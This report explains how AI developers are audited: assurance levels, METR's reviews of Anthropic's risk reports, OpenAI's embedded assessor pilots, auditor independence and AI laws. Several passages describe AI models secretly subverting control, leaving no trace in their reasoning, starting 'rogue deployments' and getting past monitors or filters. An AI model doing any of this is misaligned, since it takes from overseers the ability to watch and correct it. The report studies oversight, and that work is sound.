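The reviewer also needs a way to judge compliance. The cheapest method is to grade each commitment as the company wrote it, but this leaves a lot to interpretation. Alternatively, the company or a hired firm can turn the commitments into "controls", specific measures that a reviewer can mark as present or absent. In an example from Homewood and colleagues, the objective is that a model's safety case stays accurate after release. The five controls are two staff members who monitor the case, a procedure for escalating incidents, a system for sorting user feedback, a quarterly review of threats and a meeting after every release. These are much easier to check than the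 objective, but a company could have all five and still have an inaccurate safety case. A third method grades how mature each process is on a five-level scale, but the researchers think this probably goes beyond what a compliance review needs.

They put the choices together into three packages:

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Big Four firm | Big Four firm and an AI evaluation firm | Big Four firm and specialists in several fields |
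| Evidence | Structural | Structural and procedural, plus staff interviews | All four types |
| Method | Grade the framework as written | A short set of controls | A detailed set of controls |
| What the public learns | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
| If the company fails | No delay to any plans | Some actions wait until it complies in a few key areas | Some actions wait until it complies in a wider set of key areas |
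| Timing | When the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

Homewood and colleagues think leading companies could manage either of the first two packages for their first review. But a company that chose the minimalist package could truthfully advertise a third-party review even though the reviewer had read only high-level documents, the result was secret and failing would have had no consequences.

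The researchers concede several drawbacks. Reviewers can leak secrets, and one study they cite found 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020. Reviews take money and staff time that smaller companies may not have. A reviewer may also reach the wrong conclusion or be too lenient with a large client.

Employees may also withhold information because they fear retaliation or want to protect the value of their shares. A written record that the company knew about a danger could also count against it in court. But employees sometimes tell outside reviewers about problems they never reported to senior managers. Homewood and colleagues recommend confidential interviews and whistleblower protection. They also note that staff may behave unusually well around the time of a review. If reviews coincide with releases, this good behaviour comes when it is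 most useful.

### Why the audit covers the whole company

An audit of M alone could be accurate and still mislead, because M may be the company's safest model. Brundage and colleagues call this an "abstraction error", which means drawing a conclusion about the whole from a part that doesn't represent it. They describe four ways it can happen:

- The company has other models. Some may be research versions or internal tools with much wider permissions than the public product.
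- The model stays the same but its surroundings change. Staff might relax a filter or connect a new tool after the audit.
- Safe parts combine into an unsafe whole. M might refuse a harmful request in a chat but carry it out when a program splits the request into harmless-looking steps.
- The company protects the product better than the model file. A thief who copies M's weights can run it without any of the safeguards.

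They therefore want auditors to examine the company's models and systems, its computing hardware, and its governance. Hardware records can reveal activity that nobody mentioned to the auditor. If a company can't explain what thousands of its chips were doing in March, it may have trained a model that the auditor doesn't know about, or it may just keep poor records. Knowing who wrote a document and what they stood to gain from it helps an auditor decide how far to trust it.

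### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs. Each higher level requires more access and leaves the auditor with less to take on trust. They estimated in January 2026 when each would be feasible:

| Level | Length | Access | What the auditor still has to assume | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Questions to several versions of a model, some internal documents, key staff | Most of the company's statements are true | Already |
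| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months | Some model internals, decision records, samples of training and test logs, staff from several departments | The samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, training data and safety-related communications, with authority to examine any decision | The monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Possibly early 2027 |
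| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records across the company's infrastructure, and inspections at short notice by several independent teams | Nobody has invented a completely new way to cheat, and well-studied cryptography is sound | Possibly late 2027 |

The dates for AAL-3 and AAL-4 assumed that significant investment would begin soon, and the researchers called both uncertain.

At AAL-1, an auditor might report that it found no evidence in three weeks that M can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. A review at this level can reveal glaring gaps between a company's policies and its documents, but not between its documents and what its staff do. In some other industries, it wouldn't count as an audit. At AAL-2, the auditor could report that it repeated the company's tests and confirmed that staff followed the release procedure. Most of the independent tests in the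 nine steps above would need at least this level.

An AAL-3 audit would catch most concealment, including undisclosed large training runs. AAL-4 is for readers who assume that the company will cheat if it can. Brundage and colleagues envision using it, for example, to check whether the United States and China are keeping a safety agreement.

They estimate that AAL-1 would cost $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 $1 million or more, and the top two levels several million dollars a year, but they call these figures very uncertain. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for developers of advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for those closest to the state of the art. If a company refuses access without a good reason, they want the auditor to count the refusal against it.

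### When a conclusion expires

An audit report has to list the assumptions behind its conclusions so that the conclusions can lapse when those assumptions change. Brundage and colleagues would include the model version, the safety settings and how people access the model. An auditor might certify M only with its cyberattack filter at a stated sensitivity. If the company relaxes the filter on 20 July, the certificate is suspended or downgraded until someone reviews the change.

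Different parts of a company change at different speeds, so researchers have suggested examining governance and safety culture once or twice a year, reviewing releases and serious incidents as they happen, and using software to monitor fast-changing settings continuously. Information security and aviation already have approvals that depend on continued compliance.

The unsolved problem is how large a change must be to invalidate the certificate. If every edit to M's instructions did so, the certificate might lapse every day, but a company allowed to decide for itself would have a reason to call most changes minor. The auditor should therefore agree with the company on a list of important changes before issuing the certificate, and check the release records for changes the company failed to report.

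### Internal audit

A company's own auditors can attend every release meeting, and they know where the records are and who to ask. Homewood and colleagues add that a company can use an internal review to find and fix problems before outsiders arrive, which makes the outside review cheaper. They see internal and outside review as complements.

Even if internal auditors don't report to the people who build the products, executives in charge of both groups may control the auditors' budget and decide whether anyone outside the company sees their findings. An outsider who hears that an internal audit found no problems can't tell whether there were any. Brundage and colleagues therefore consider internal audit insufficient by itself, even when a company describes it as independent.

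In 2025, Anthropic's internal Alignment Stress-Testing Team and the outside organization METR each reviewed the company's pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models, and Anthropic published both reviews together. According to *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, the staff who wrote the report largely agreed with both reviews but did not endorse every concern. Anthropic released internal criticism that its own report team partly disputed, which is some evidence that the internal reviewers could speak freely. An outside auditor can use an internal review like this to decide where to look, then repeat some of its checks before relying on the rest.

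### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR (2025) judged that Anthropic's redactions to the public version of that pilot report were justified on balance. METR (2026) then reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic provided the unredacted text, a draft of its internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR assessed the redactions by their scope, the reasons Anthropic gave, the public's interest in the information, and how much the redacted passages mattered.

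METR published the third review, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), on 8 May, and it found more fault. It covered a section of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, which argued that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Most of Anthropic's autonomy tests had become too easy for Opus 4.6, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

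The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", which meant a chance below 50%. If sixteen people had each put the chance at 45%, which is not very low, they would all have chosen that answer.

Five employees initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR learned from correspondence with the company that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR also objected that Anthropic had followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, and that the survey asked about abilities "we don't expect to see".

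METR also disputed Anthropic's argument that the risk was low because Opus 4.6 couldn't fully automate AI research. METR replied that progress could accelerate dramatically even without full automation, for example if AI did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people chose the overall direction. METR thought Anthropic was probably right to treat AI research as an early warning for other fields, but wanted an explicit argument for it.

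METR saw only summaries of Anthropic's conversations with the five employees. It lacked the expertise to compare AI research with fields such as biology and cybersecurity, and it did not assess whether Anthropic was right to keep the survey and other evidence private.

METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it found the report's evidence inadequate and would probably have disagreed based on that evidence alone. It agreed because of its own tests of the model and because there were no credible reports, after months of public use, that Opus 4.6 had automated research in any important field. Anthropic didn't have the evidence from public use when it decided to release the model, so METR's agreement doesn't show that Anthropic had enough evidence at the time.

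METR wrote two versions of the review. The first assesses Anthropic's original text, and the second allows for corrections METR expected the company to make, such as disclosing the missing answer. METR tells readers to use the first. If it had published only the second, readers would have had less reason to notice the mistake.

The work took about two months. The conclusion covered only Opus 4.6 and less capable models, not Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable Anthropic model that already existed by then. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but allowed the review to appear without redactions.

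METR has also looked beyond a single model. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and information about how staff used and monitored AI. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments" (groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission) but could not have made them very hard to stop. The companies could not veto the public report, but any of them could have withdrawn silently before approving the use of its information. METR also admits that it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment.

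These reviews are not yet routine. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, one of the company's governing bodies, had the power to request an outside review of the company's August 2026 risk report but had not done so, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

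## Who the auditors are and on what terms they work

Anthropic could have vetoed METR's critical review of its risk report, and the public might then never have heard that the review existed. Independence therefore depends on the reviewer's contract as well as the reviewer's honesty. For an audit of the example log, six powers matter:

- **Choosing the auditor.** The team could talk to several auditors and hire the one who seems most sympathetic.
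- **Paying.** An auditor who hopes for next year's contract has a reason to be gentle this year.
- **Setting the scope.** The team could ask for an audit of the 9,950 ordinary answers and leave out the 50 emergencies.
- **Approving staff.** It could turn down the one doctor who has criticised the assistant.
- **Redacting.** It could remove the evidence from a report and leave only the conclusion.
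- **Deciding on publication.** It could keep a bad report secret.

A team's veto over publication can mislead readers even when every auditor is honest. Suppose slightly more than 1% of the answers are unjustified, and five auditors each use a method that would pass such a log 5% of the time. The chance that at least one of them passes it is 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%. The team could then publish that report and withhold the other four.

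Refusing payment doesn't make an auditor fully independent either. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, although companies have given it access to models and free use of them. A company that dislikes a report can deny METR the access it needs to assess the next model. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, add that assessors may own shares in an AI company or later take a job at one. Some qualified assessors come from these companies and usually can't sell their shares for some time after leaving.

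### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence that such arrangements change what auditors report comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. Polluting plants there had to have private auditors measure their emissions, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment on 473 plants with the state's pollution regulator. About half the plants kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers made four changes:

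1. They assigned auditors to plants at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
3. Other technicians repeated some of the auditors' measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (dust and soot), when the true figure was 59%. Many of their readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants they audited also reduced their pollution, perhaps because they could no longer count on a favorable report.

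Because the researchers made the changes at the same time, the experiment doesn't show how much each change contributed. Knowing that someone might repeat the measurement may have mattered more than who paid for it.

The repeat measurements are also the hardest part to copy for AI. A chimney's emissions have a true value that a second technician can measure. The two reviewers who graded the log in the invented example agreed at a rate little better than chance, so paying auditors to match a second reviewer would partly reward them for guessing what that reviewer thinks. Repeat checks would work better on facts, such as whether an answer gave the right emergency number or whether the auditor opened every entry in the sample.

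### The dispute over a market of AI auditors

Some proposals would let AI developers choose among competing private auditors. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI governance nonprofit Fathom, wants the government to set safety standards and license "independent verification organizations" to check whether developers meet them. A developer that joins the scheme and gets certified would be protected from some kinds of legal liability. Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic described a similar idea in 2023.

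Scholl argues in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that letting AI companies choose and pay their own government-certified auditors would repeat the failure of the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks bundled loans into packages and paid the agencies to rate them. If an employee of one agency thought a package didn't deserve the top rating, the bank could take its business to a more compliant agency. The government had certified these agencies too, but any penalty for bad ratings was years away and too small to threaten their survival, while an agency that refused to go along would have lost customers immediately.

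Penalties for bad auditing can be small. Scholl notes that the accountants of FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange, faced a fine of $745,000. Suppose an auditor earns $500,000 a year in profit from a client who would leave if the auditor became stricter. After ten years, the auditor could pay that fine and still be more than $4 million ahead.

He also doubts that customers would demand strict auditors. Someone buying a building wants a strict fire inspection because their own property might burn. Much of the harm from an AI system's failure could fall on people other than the buyer, so the buyer may prefer a system that has more features and meets only the minimum requirements.

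The proposals include some protection against lax auditors. The government could withdraw the licence of a verification organisation whose clients fail to meet the standards, and in Hadfield and Clark's version, the private regulator could also penalise developers. Freedman mainly argues that separating technical findings from political decisions would insulate the facts from politics. Scholl replies that vaccines are a political issue even though the facts show they are safe.

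The threat of losing a licence works only if the government finds out about bad audits soon enough. For rare, catastrophic risks, an auditor could pass unsafe systems for years before anything went wrong. The government could find out sooner by having a second organisation repeat a sample of the audits, as the researchers in Gujarat did. As Scholl describes the proposal, neither version relies on this.

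Assigning auditors at random would stop developers from shopping for a lenient one. Scholl objects that it would also remove the competition that is supposed to make auditors improve. That objection seems too strong, because a regulator could assign the work at random but give a larger share to organisations whose findings are confirmed when others repeat their audits. Auditors would then compete to be accurate rather than to please clients, though nobody has tested this for AI.

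Koivula and Tlaie propose a pooled fund, run by an independent nonprofit, that would choose and pay the assessors. Each leading AI company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, a contribution they estimate at $10 million to $50 million. Assessors would rotate between companies after a set period and could report interference through a protected channel.

This would take the first two powers away from the company, but the company could still restrict access or redact the report. Rotation would also mean losing an assessor's knowledge of the company's systems, which a replacement might need months to acquire. And unless a law required the contributions, a company that disliked the fund's choice of assessor could stop paying.

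### OpenAI's earlier terms

OpenAI has published more than most companies about its agreements with outside assessors. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company wrote that it offered to pay all the assessors, that some declined, and that no payment depended on the results. But it reviewed and approved their publications for confidentiality and accuracy.

The contract excerpts in the same post show that assessors had to submit research to OpenAI for written approval before publishing it. Confidential information included unreleased models and everything they produced. It also included the terms of the agreement, so an assessor would have needed OpenAI's permission to tell readers about these restrictions.

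Between 21 July and 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research tried a closer arrangement, in which each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers saw internal code and documents and spoke to some technical staff. OpenAI staff accompanied them on site, and the devices OpenAI issued them stayed in the building.

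OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary that OpenAI had the right to redact. METR and Redwood couldn't independently disclose the redactions, so readers can't judge how much is missing. Both organizations said they expected more transparency in future.

### The four embedded assessments

In September 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November, the company announced pilots with four embedded assessors, outside evaluators who work within its premises and systems under agreed terms. Apollo Research studies whether AI models scheme against their developers. Goodfire studies how models work internally, a field called interpretability. METR and Transluce are nonprofits that evaluate AI systems.

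| Assessor | What it examines | Scale of the work | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months | Yes |
| Goodfire | The internals of models during training, to find and correct unwanted behaviour | A group of interpretability researchers | Yes |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run, with a second assessment under discussion | No |
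| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests are good enough | Six weeks from early December, with about eight more planned for early 2027 | No |

The payment details come from Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026), which also reports that METR and Transluce could accept credits for using models or computers.

Goodfire's work looks least like an audit. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve the models, although Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz, on his blog thezvi, thinks the work looks a lot like contracting. He cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. He is glad OpenAI is getting the help, but a contractor who helps fix a model isn't well placed to certify it afterwards.

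METR has more freedom to set its own priorities and design its own experiments, but only on the chosen training run and within agreed limits on access. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that this is less than METR's proposal for a broad survey of misalignment. METR had also asked to study internal incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face. If METR finds nothing wrong, that will be evidence about one run, which may not be typical.

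### Apollo's four claims

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) defines the target as attempts by models to subvert the alignment or control of themselves or their successors. Apollo will test four claims:

1. Training did not give the models an incentive for subversion.
2. Strong tests, including deliberate attacks, do not bring subversion out.
3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
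4. The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

Apollo could disprove the third claim with one clear example, but it will struggle to support the claim because OpenAI has limited Apollo's access to agreed models and periods. The third claim also depends partly on the fourth. If models can subvert their controls without leaving a trace in their written reasoning, a search of that reasoning could miss their attempts. This is a serious possibility because OpenAI itself found that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor.

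EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot and that researchers at Nightingale, an AI safety group, thought Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive finding. The report is unconfirmed and may only be describing the limits that Apollo had disclosed in November.

### What Apollo and Transluce agreed to

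Apollo and Transluce both disclosed their terms in some detail. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* appeared three days before OpenAI's announcement.

| Term | Apollo Research | Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Relevant code and data, records of training runs, and intermediate versions of models | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected alignment tests, many past transcripts, and safety case documents |
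| Refusals | OpenAI can withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but not because it is unfavourable | Transluce can ask for more access, and OpenAI decides |
| Interviews | OpenAI selects the employees, and Apollo can suggest names | OpenAI provides researchers who can explain the context |
| Redaction | OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including supporting evidence | OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove non-public information |
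| Publication | Two reports | One report, with no results about internal-only models |

OpenAI must also approve the staff whom Transluce sends. It can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are reasonable grounds, but a company could also cite any of these grounds to keep out a persistent critic. Transluce keeps editorial control of its report. OpenAI pays for the computing and provides the devices and workspace.

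Redaction causes a problem even when both sides act in good faith, because unfavourable evidence is often also confidential. Suppose Apollo finds that a particular trick disables OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI would have a good security reason to remove the details, and readers would have to take the finding on trust. Apollo can publicly explain how redactions affect its conclusions, and Transluce can say if OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its own. These terms improve on the confidentiality clauses OpenAI published in 2025.

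Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models, and this restriction may matter more than the redactions. Transluce will have access to at least one such model, and a company's unreleased models may be its most capable. Suppose the released models deceive the tester in 1% of tests and the internal one does so in 20%. Transluce could publish only the 1% figure, so the public report would be accurate but give a much better impression than the full one. Transluce doesn't say whether it could publish the 20% figure if OpenAI released the model before the report came out.

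The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can take a disagreement to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the committee, or directly to the committee. According to Infobae, the committee will also be able to talk to assessors without going through management. So bad news about an internal model would reach people with some authority, but the public would have to trust them to act on it.

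### What employees can tell an assessor

Employees can tell an assessor about problems that the documents omit, but OpenAI controls much of this contact. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee who wants to report a manager's mistake may not want the company to know about the conversation.

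Apollo can publish what staff tell it in approved conversations only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. For example, if an engineer says that staff ignored an alarm from the monitoring system in October, Apollo could use the alarm records to confirm this. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

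This protects OpenAI from rumours, since the engineer may be wrong. An attestation also gives readers stronger evidence than an anonymous remark. But a company could refuse to attest to a true statement. If Apollo can't access the alarm records either, readers will learn only that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

OpenAI employees also have to consider that the company dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, in early October 2026. Korbak had been a contact for outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. The company said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures".

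They dispute this and say they don't believe their dealings with outsiders ever went beyond what their jobs required. Wang says she accidentally opened an executive's email, which she could still see because of an error by OpenAI's IT staff, and reported it within minutes. Balesni says he was working with senior executives and the board on an agreement between companies to keep AI reasoning comprehensible. He says someone told him that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety organisations.

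Both accounts appear in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), a Fortune opinion piece whose three writers help AI whistleblowers and side with the researchers. According to the piece, OpenAI repeated its allegation without offering further evidence. Outsiders can't tell who is right from these statements alone. A company can legitimately dismiss people who leak secrets, but it can also use leaking as a pretext to dismiss people who tell assessors too much.

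The dismissals could discourage staff from talking to assessors in either case. An employee who can't tell which conversations led to the dismissals may avoid all such conversations. OpenAI could reduce this fear by giving staff a written list of what they may tell assessors without asking permission. An auditor should ask to see this list before giving much weight to interviews in which nobody complained.

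### The promise of employee-like access

Many AI safety researchers think the November pilots fall far short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, Nightingale's founder, told NPR that the assessors have very narrow access and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. None of them can read employees' conversations on OpenAI's internal Slack.

METR wrote in October that evaluators should ideally have about as much access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The magazine objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors examine and gives each of them different terms. The article discloses that the magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright. OpenAI denies the allegations in that suit.

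The three dismissed researchers also see the pilots as a retreat. Balesni recalled that outside auditors were negotiating for small improvements in access during his last week, and that when he asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's commitment, nobody had a good answer. Korbak said on X that embedded auditing works only if auditors really get an employee's access, instead of being "hired to do a specific job", as NPR quoted him.

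Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots but objects that none of the four assessments will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. For an auditor, this may be the most important criticism. Transluce's planned follow-up will come closer to such a check, because it will examine how test results inform decisions to release models. Until then, OpenAI could skip a step in its release procedure, and none of the assessors would have a reason to look for the omission.

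OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, and it expects to deepen these relationships and share what it learns. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company is giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI also presents the pilots as part of its commitments under the White House accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

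OpenAI has not delivered the employee-like access it promised. Transluce states that its own access is not comparable to an employee's. There are good reasons to limit access. AI companies worry that embedded staff could take secrets to rivals, and an assessor with one well-defined claim to test may learn more in six weeks than one who explores freely. But these are reasons for OpenAI not to have made the promise in the first place. The pilots may still be valuable, because they give outsiders raw reasoning, training records and intermediate models that most earlier evaluators never saw.

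Anthropic was the first to promise independent embedded evaluators with employee-level access, and Altman made his promise in response. METR has since published a report on how AI is speeding up Anthropic's development of new models. According to NPR, the report added to concern about how close companies are to having AI build more powerful AI without human help. NPR attributes the report to outside evaluators and does not describe it as a result of the embedded programme. "Employee-level" describes only how much evaluators can see, so readers of any report from the programme will also need to know who chose the evaluators and whether Anthropic could redact or block what they wrote.

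### Reporting what the company refused

Almost every assessor works under some restrictions, so readers need to know what they are. Transluce has promised to document its conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum that sets minimum operating conditions for evaluators. A common standard makes it easier to compare assessments at different companies and to notice when a condition is missing. But a reference to AEF-1 is not a mark of quality, because an assessor can use the standard to document conditions that fall short of it.

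Transluce will also list the access it requested, which requests OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. For example, an assessor of the advice assistant could report that 1,000 test conversations revealed no serious failures. If the report added that the team had granted three requests for access and refused two, for users' complaints and for the conversations that users had abandoned, readers would know that the assessor couldn't look in the two places where failures were most likely to be.

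Publishing refusals also changes the company's incentives, because a secret refusal has no consequences for it. When refusals are public, readers can reasonably become more suspicious of a company that refuses, so a company with nothing to hide has a reason to grant the request. The assessor should also report the company's reason for refusing, because withholding medical conversations, for example, may protect patients.

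The number of refusals means little by itself. A company could grant 19 harmless requests and refuse the only important one, then advertise that it had approved 95% of them. Assessors may also avoid requests they expect the company to refuse, especially if they hope to be invited back, and they can't ask for records they don't know exist. An assessor can partly solve this by first asking for an inventory of the relevant models, tests and logs. If the company refuses to provide one, the assessor should state that at the top of the report.

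## What existing standards and laws require

An assessor can publish a company's refusals but can't overrule them, as a law can. A recognised standard can give the auditor criteria that would otherwise have to come from the company. Several laws and standards now apply to AI, but none of the main ones requires an auditor to decide whether a particular answer was justified.

### What a pass means under each instrument

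| Instrument | What it makes someone check | What the team behind the example log could truthfully say after passing |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The management system: policies, responsibilities and routines | "We have a process for managing our assistant's risks." |
| SOC 2 | Controls over a service, such as who can change it | "Our controls worked from January to June." |
| EU AI Act, Articles 12 and 19 | Records: whether the system logs events and the provider keeps the logs | "Our system keeps logs." |
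| Laws on safety frameworks | A developer's conduct against its own framework | "We did what we published." |

ISO and the IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in 2023. A certifier checks whether an organisation has an AI policy, assesses risks, measures its performance and corrects what goes wrong. An annex lists 38 controls, including one on event logs, and the organisation can leave some out if it justifies each omission. Suppose the team sets a target of 80% correct emergency answers but measures 76%. It could still get its certificate because it measured the shortfall and wrote a plan to improve.

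A second standard, ISO/IEC 42006, has set requirements for the certifiers since 2025, including what their auditors must know. Customers can use it to tell a competent certifier from a firm that just sells certificates, but it doesn't change what the certificate covers.

For a SOC 2 report, an accountant examines a service company's controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). The security criteria are compulsory, and the company chooses whether to add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date. For a Type 2 report, the accountant also tests whether the controls worked over a period of months, for example by picking 25 changes to an AI assistant's instructions and looking for a record of each approval.

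Processing integrity, which sounds closest to the team's claim, covers whether processing is complete, valid, accurate, timely and authorised, but the accountant judges this against the company's own objectives. The accountant could confirm that the assistant delivered every answer promptly and unaltered without asking a doctor whether any of the advice was right. Companies usually show the full report only to customers and business partners, so someone who sees a SOC 2 badge on a website can't tell which controls failed.

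Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires "high-risk" systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system works in use. The article specifies the logs' contents only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Those logs must include the times of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. For other systems, Article 12 does not require a reason for each output or a tamper-evident log.

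Under Article 19, providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws require something different. If a family complains about the assistant's advice in the eighth month, the provider may already have lawfully deleted the record.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring software. For AI in regulated products, such as some medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028.

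The advice assistant may not be high-risk under the Act. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes triaging emergency patients, but the team could say that its assistant only gives general information. Even for most uses on the list, the provider assesses its own compliance without an outside auditor.

Under Article 86 of the EU AI Act, if a company uses certain high-risk systems to make a decision that significantly affects someone, that person can ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. But the article does not require anyone independent to test the explanation.

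### Rules for the largest developers

Developers of the most advanced models, often called frontier developers, face another set of rules, mostly about safety frameworks. The table describes the 2025 versions of SB 813 and AB 1405, which are California bills.

| Instrument | Whom it covers | From when | What they must do or publish | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, safety and security chapter | Signatories whose models pose "systemic risk", which the AI Act presumes above 10²⁵ training operations | Duties under the Act since August 2025; enforcement powers since August 2026 | Give the EU's AI Office a framework and a report on each model; publish summaries where necessary to assess or reduce the risks | Outside evaluators, with exceptions |
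| California's SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ training operations; most duties fall on those with over $500 million in annual revenue | 1 January 2026 | Publish and follow a framework; publish a report with each new model; report serious incidents to the state, usually within 15 days | Not required, but large developers must disclose how far they used outside evaluators |
| New York's RAISE Act | Broadly the same large developers | 1 January 2027 | Publish a framework; report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours | Not required |
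| SB 813 | Developers that volunteer | No fixed date for developers | Meet the standards of a private body that the state has approved, in return for some protection in lawsuits | Yes, for volunteers |
| AB 1405 | AI auditors | January 2027 | Enrol with the state before carrying out audits that state law requires | Regulates auditors but doesn't require audits |
| White House accord | The six companies that signed | 29 September 2026 | Maintain internal controls and a board committee | Promised, but not legally enforceable |

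Illinois's SB 315 and the proposed federal FRONTIER Act cover the same group of developers. A company could comply with one but not the other, so auditors who report that a company is "compliant" have to name the law and the version.

SB 53 does the most to make it a legal duty for developers to follow their own frameworks. If a large developer breaks its framework, the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Developers report incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, and the law also protects whistleblowers, as SlashGear's *How California Leads The Way* explains. OpenAI's promise to publish material changes to its framework within 30 days, with reasons, matches a requirement of the law.

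In February 2026, within weeks of SB 53 taking effect, Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking the safety commitments in its framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. The model was the first that OpenAI put in its "high" risk category for cybersecurity. A year earlier, the claim would have been mainly a criticism of OpenAI's conduct, but under SB 53 the attorney general could take such a claim to court, where the wording of the framework would matter a great deal.

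SB 53 does much less to ensure that frameworks are adequate. A large developer has to describe how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, for example, but the law doesn't say where they should be. It may encourage companies to promise less, because a company that wrote "we may pause" is harder to penalise than one that wrote "we will". In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter California bill that would have required shutdown controls, safety tests before release and yearly third-party audits.

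The EU's code requires companies to use outside evaluators unless the model is as safe as one already assessed, or they have searched for qualified evaluators and found none. Companies must give these evaluators "appropriate" access. Charnock and colleagues point out that this may mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or something "more innovative", and that the code doesn't specify which access methods belong to each. They suggest that best practice corresponds to black-box access and that only the most innovative option means white-box access. If they are right, an auditor couldn't fault a company that let evaluators ask the model questions but refused to show them its internals. AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard, is similarly weak because it requires "sufficient" technical access.

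Companies can decline to sign the code, as Meta did in 2025, but they must then show in another way that they comply with the AI Act. The White House accord is not legally binding, so if OpenAI cancelled the embedded assessments that it counts towards its commitments there, nobody could use the accord to make it resume them.

### How earlier audit mandates worked

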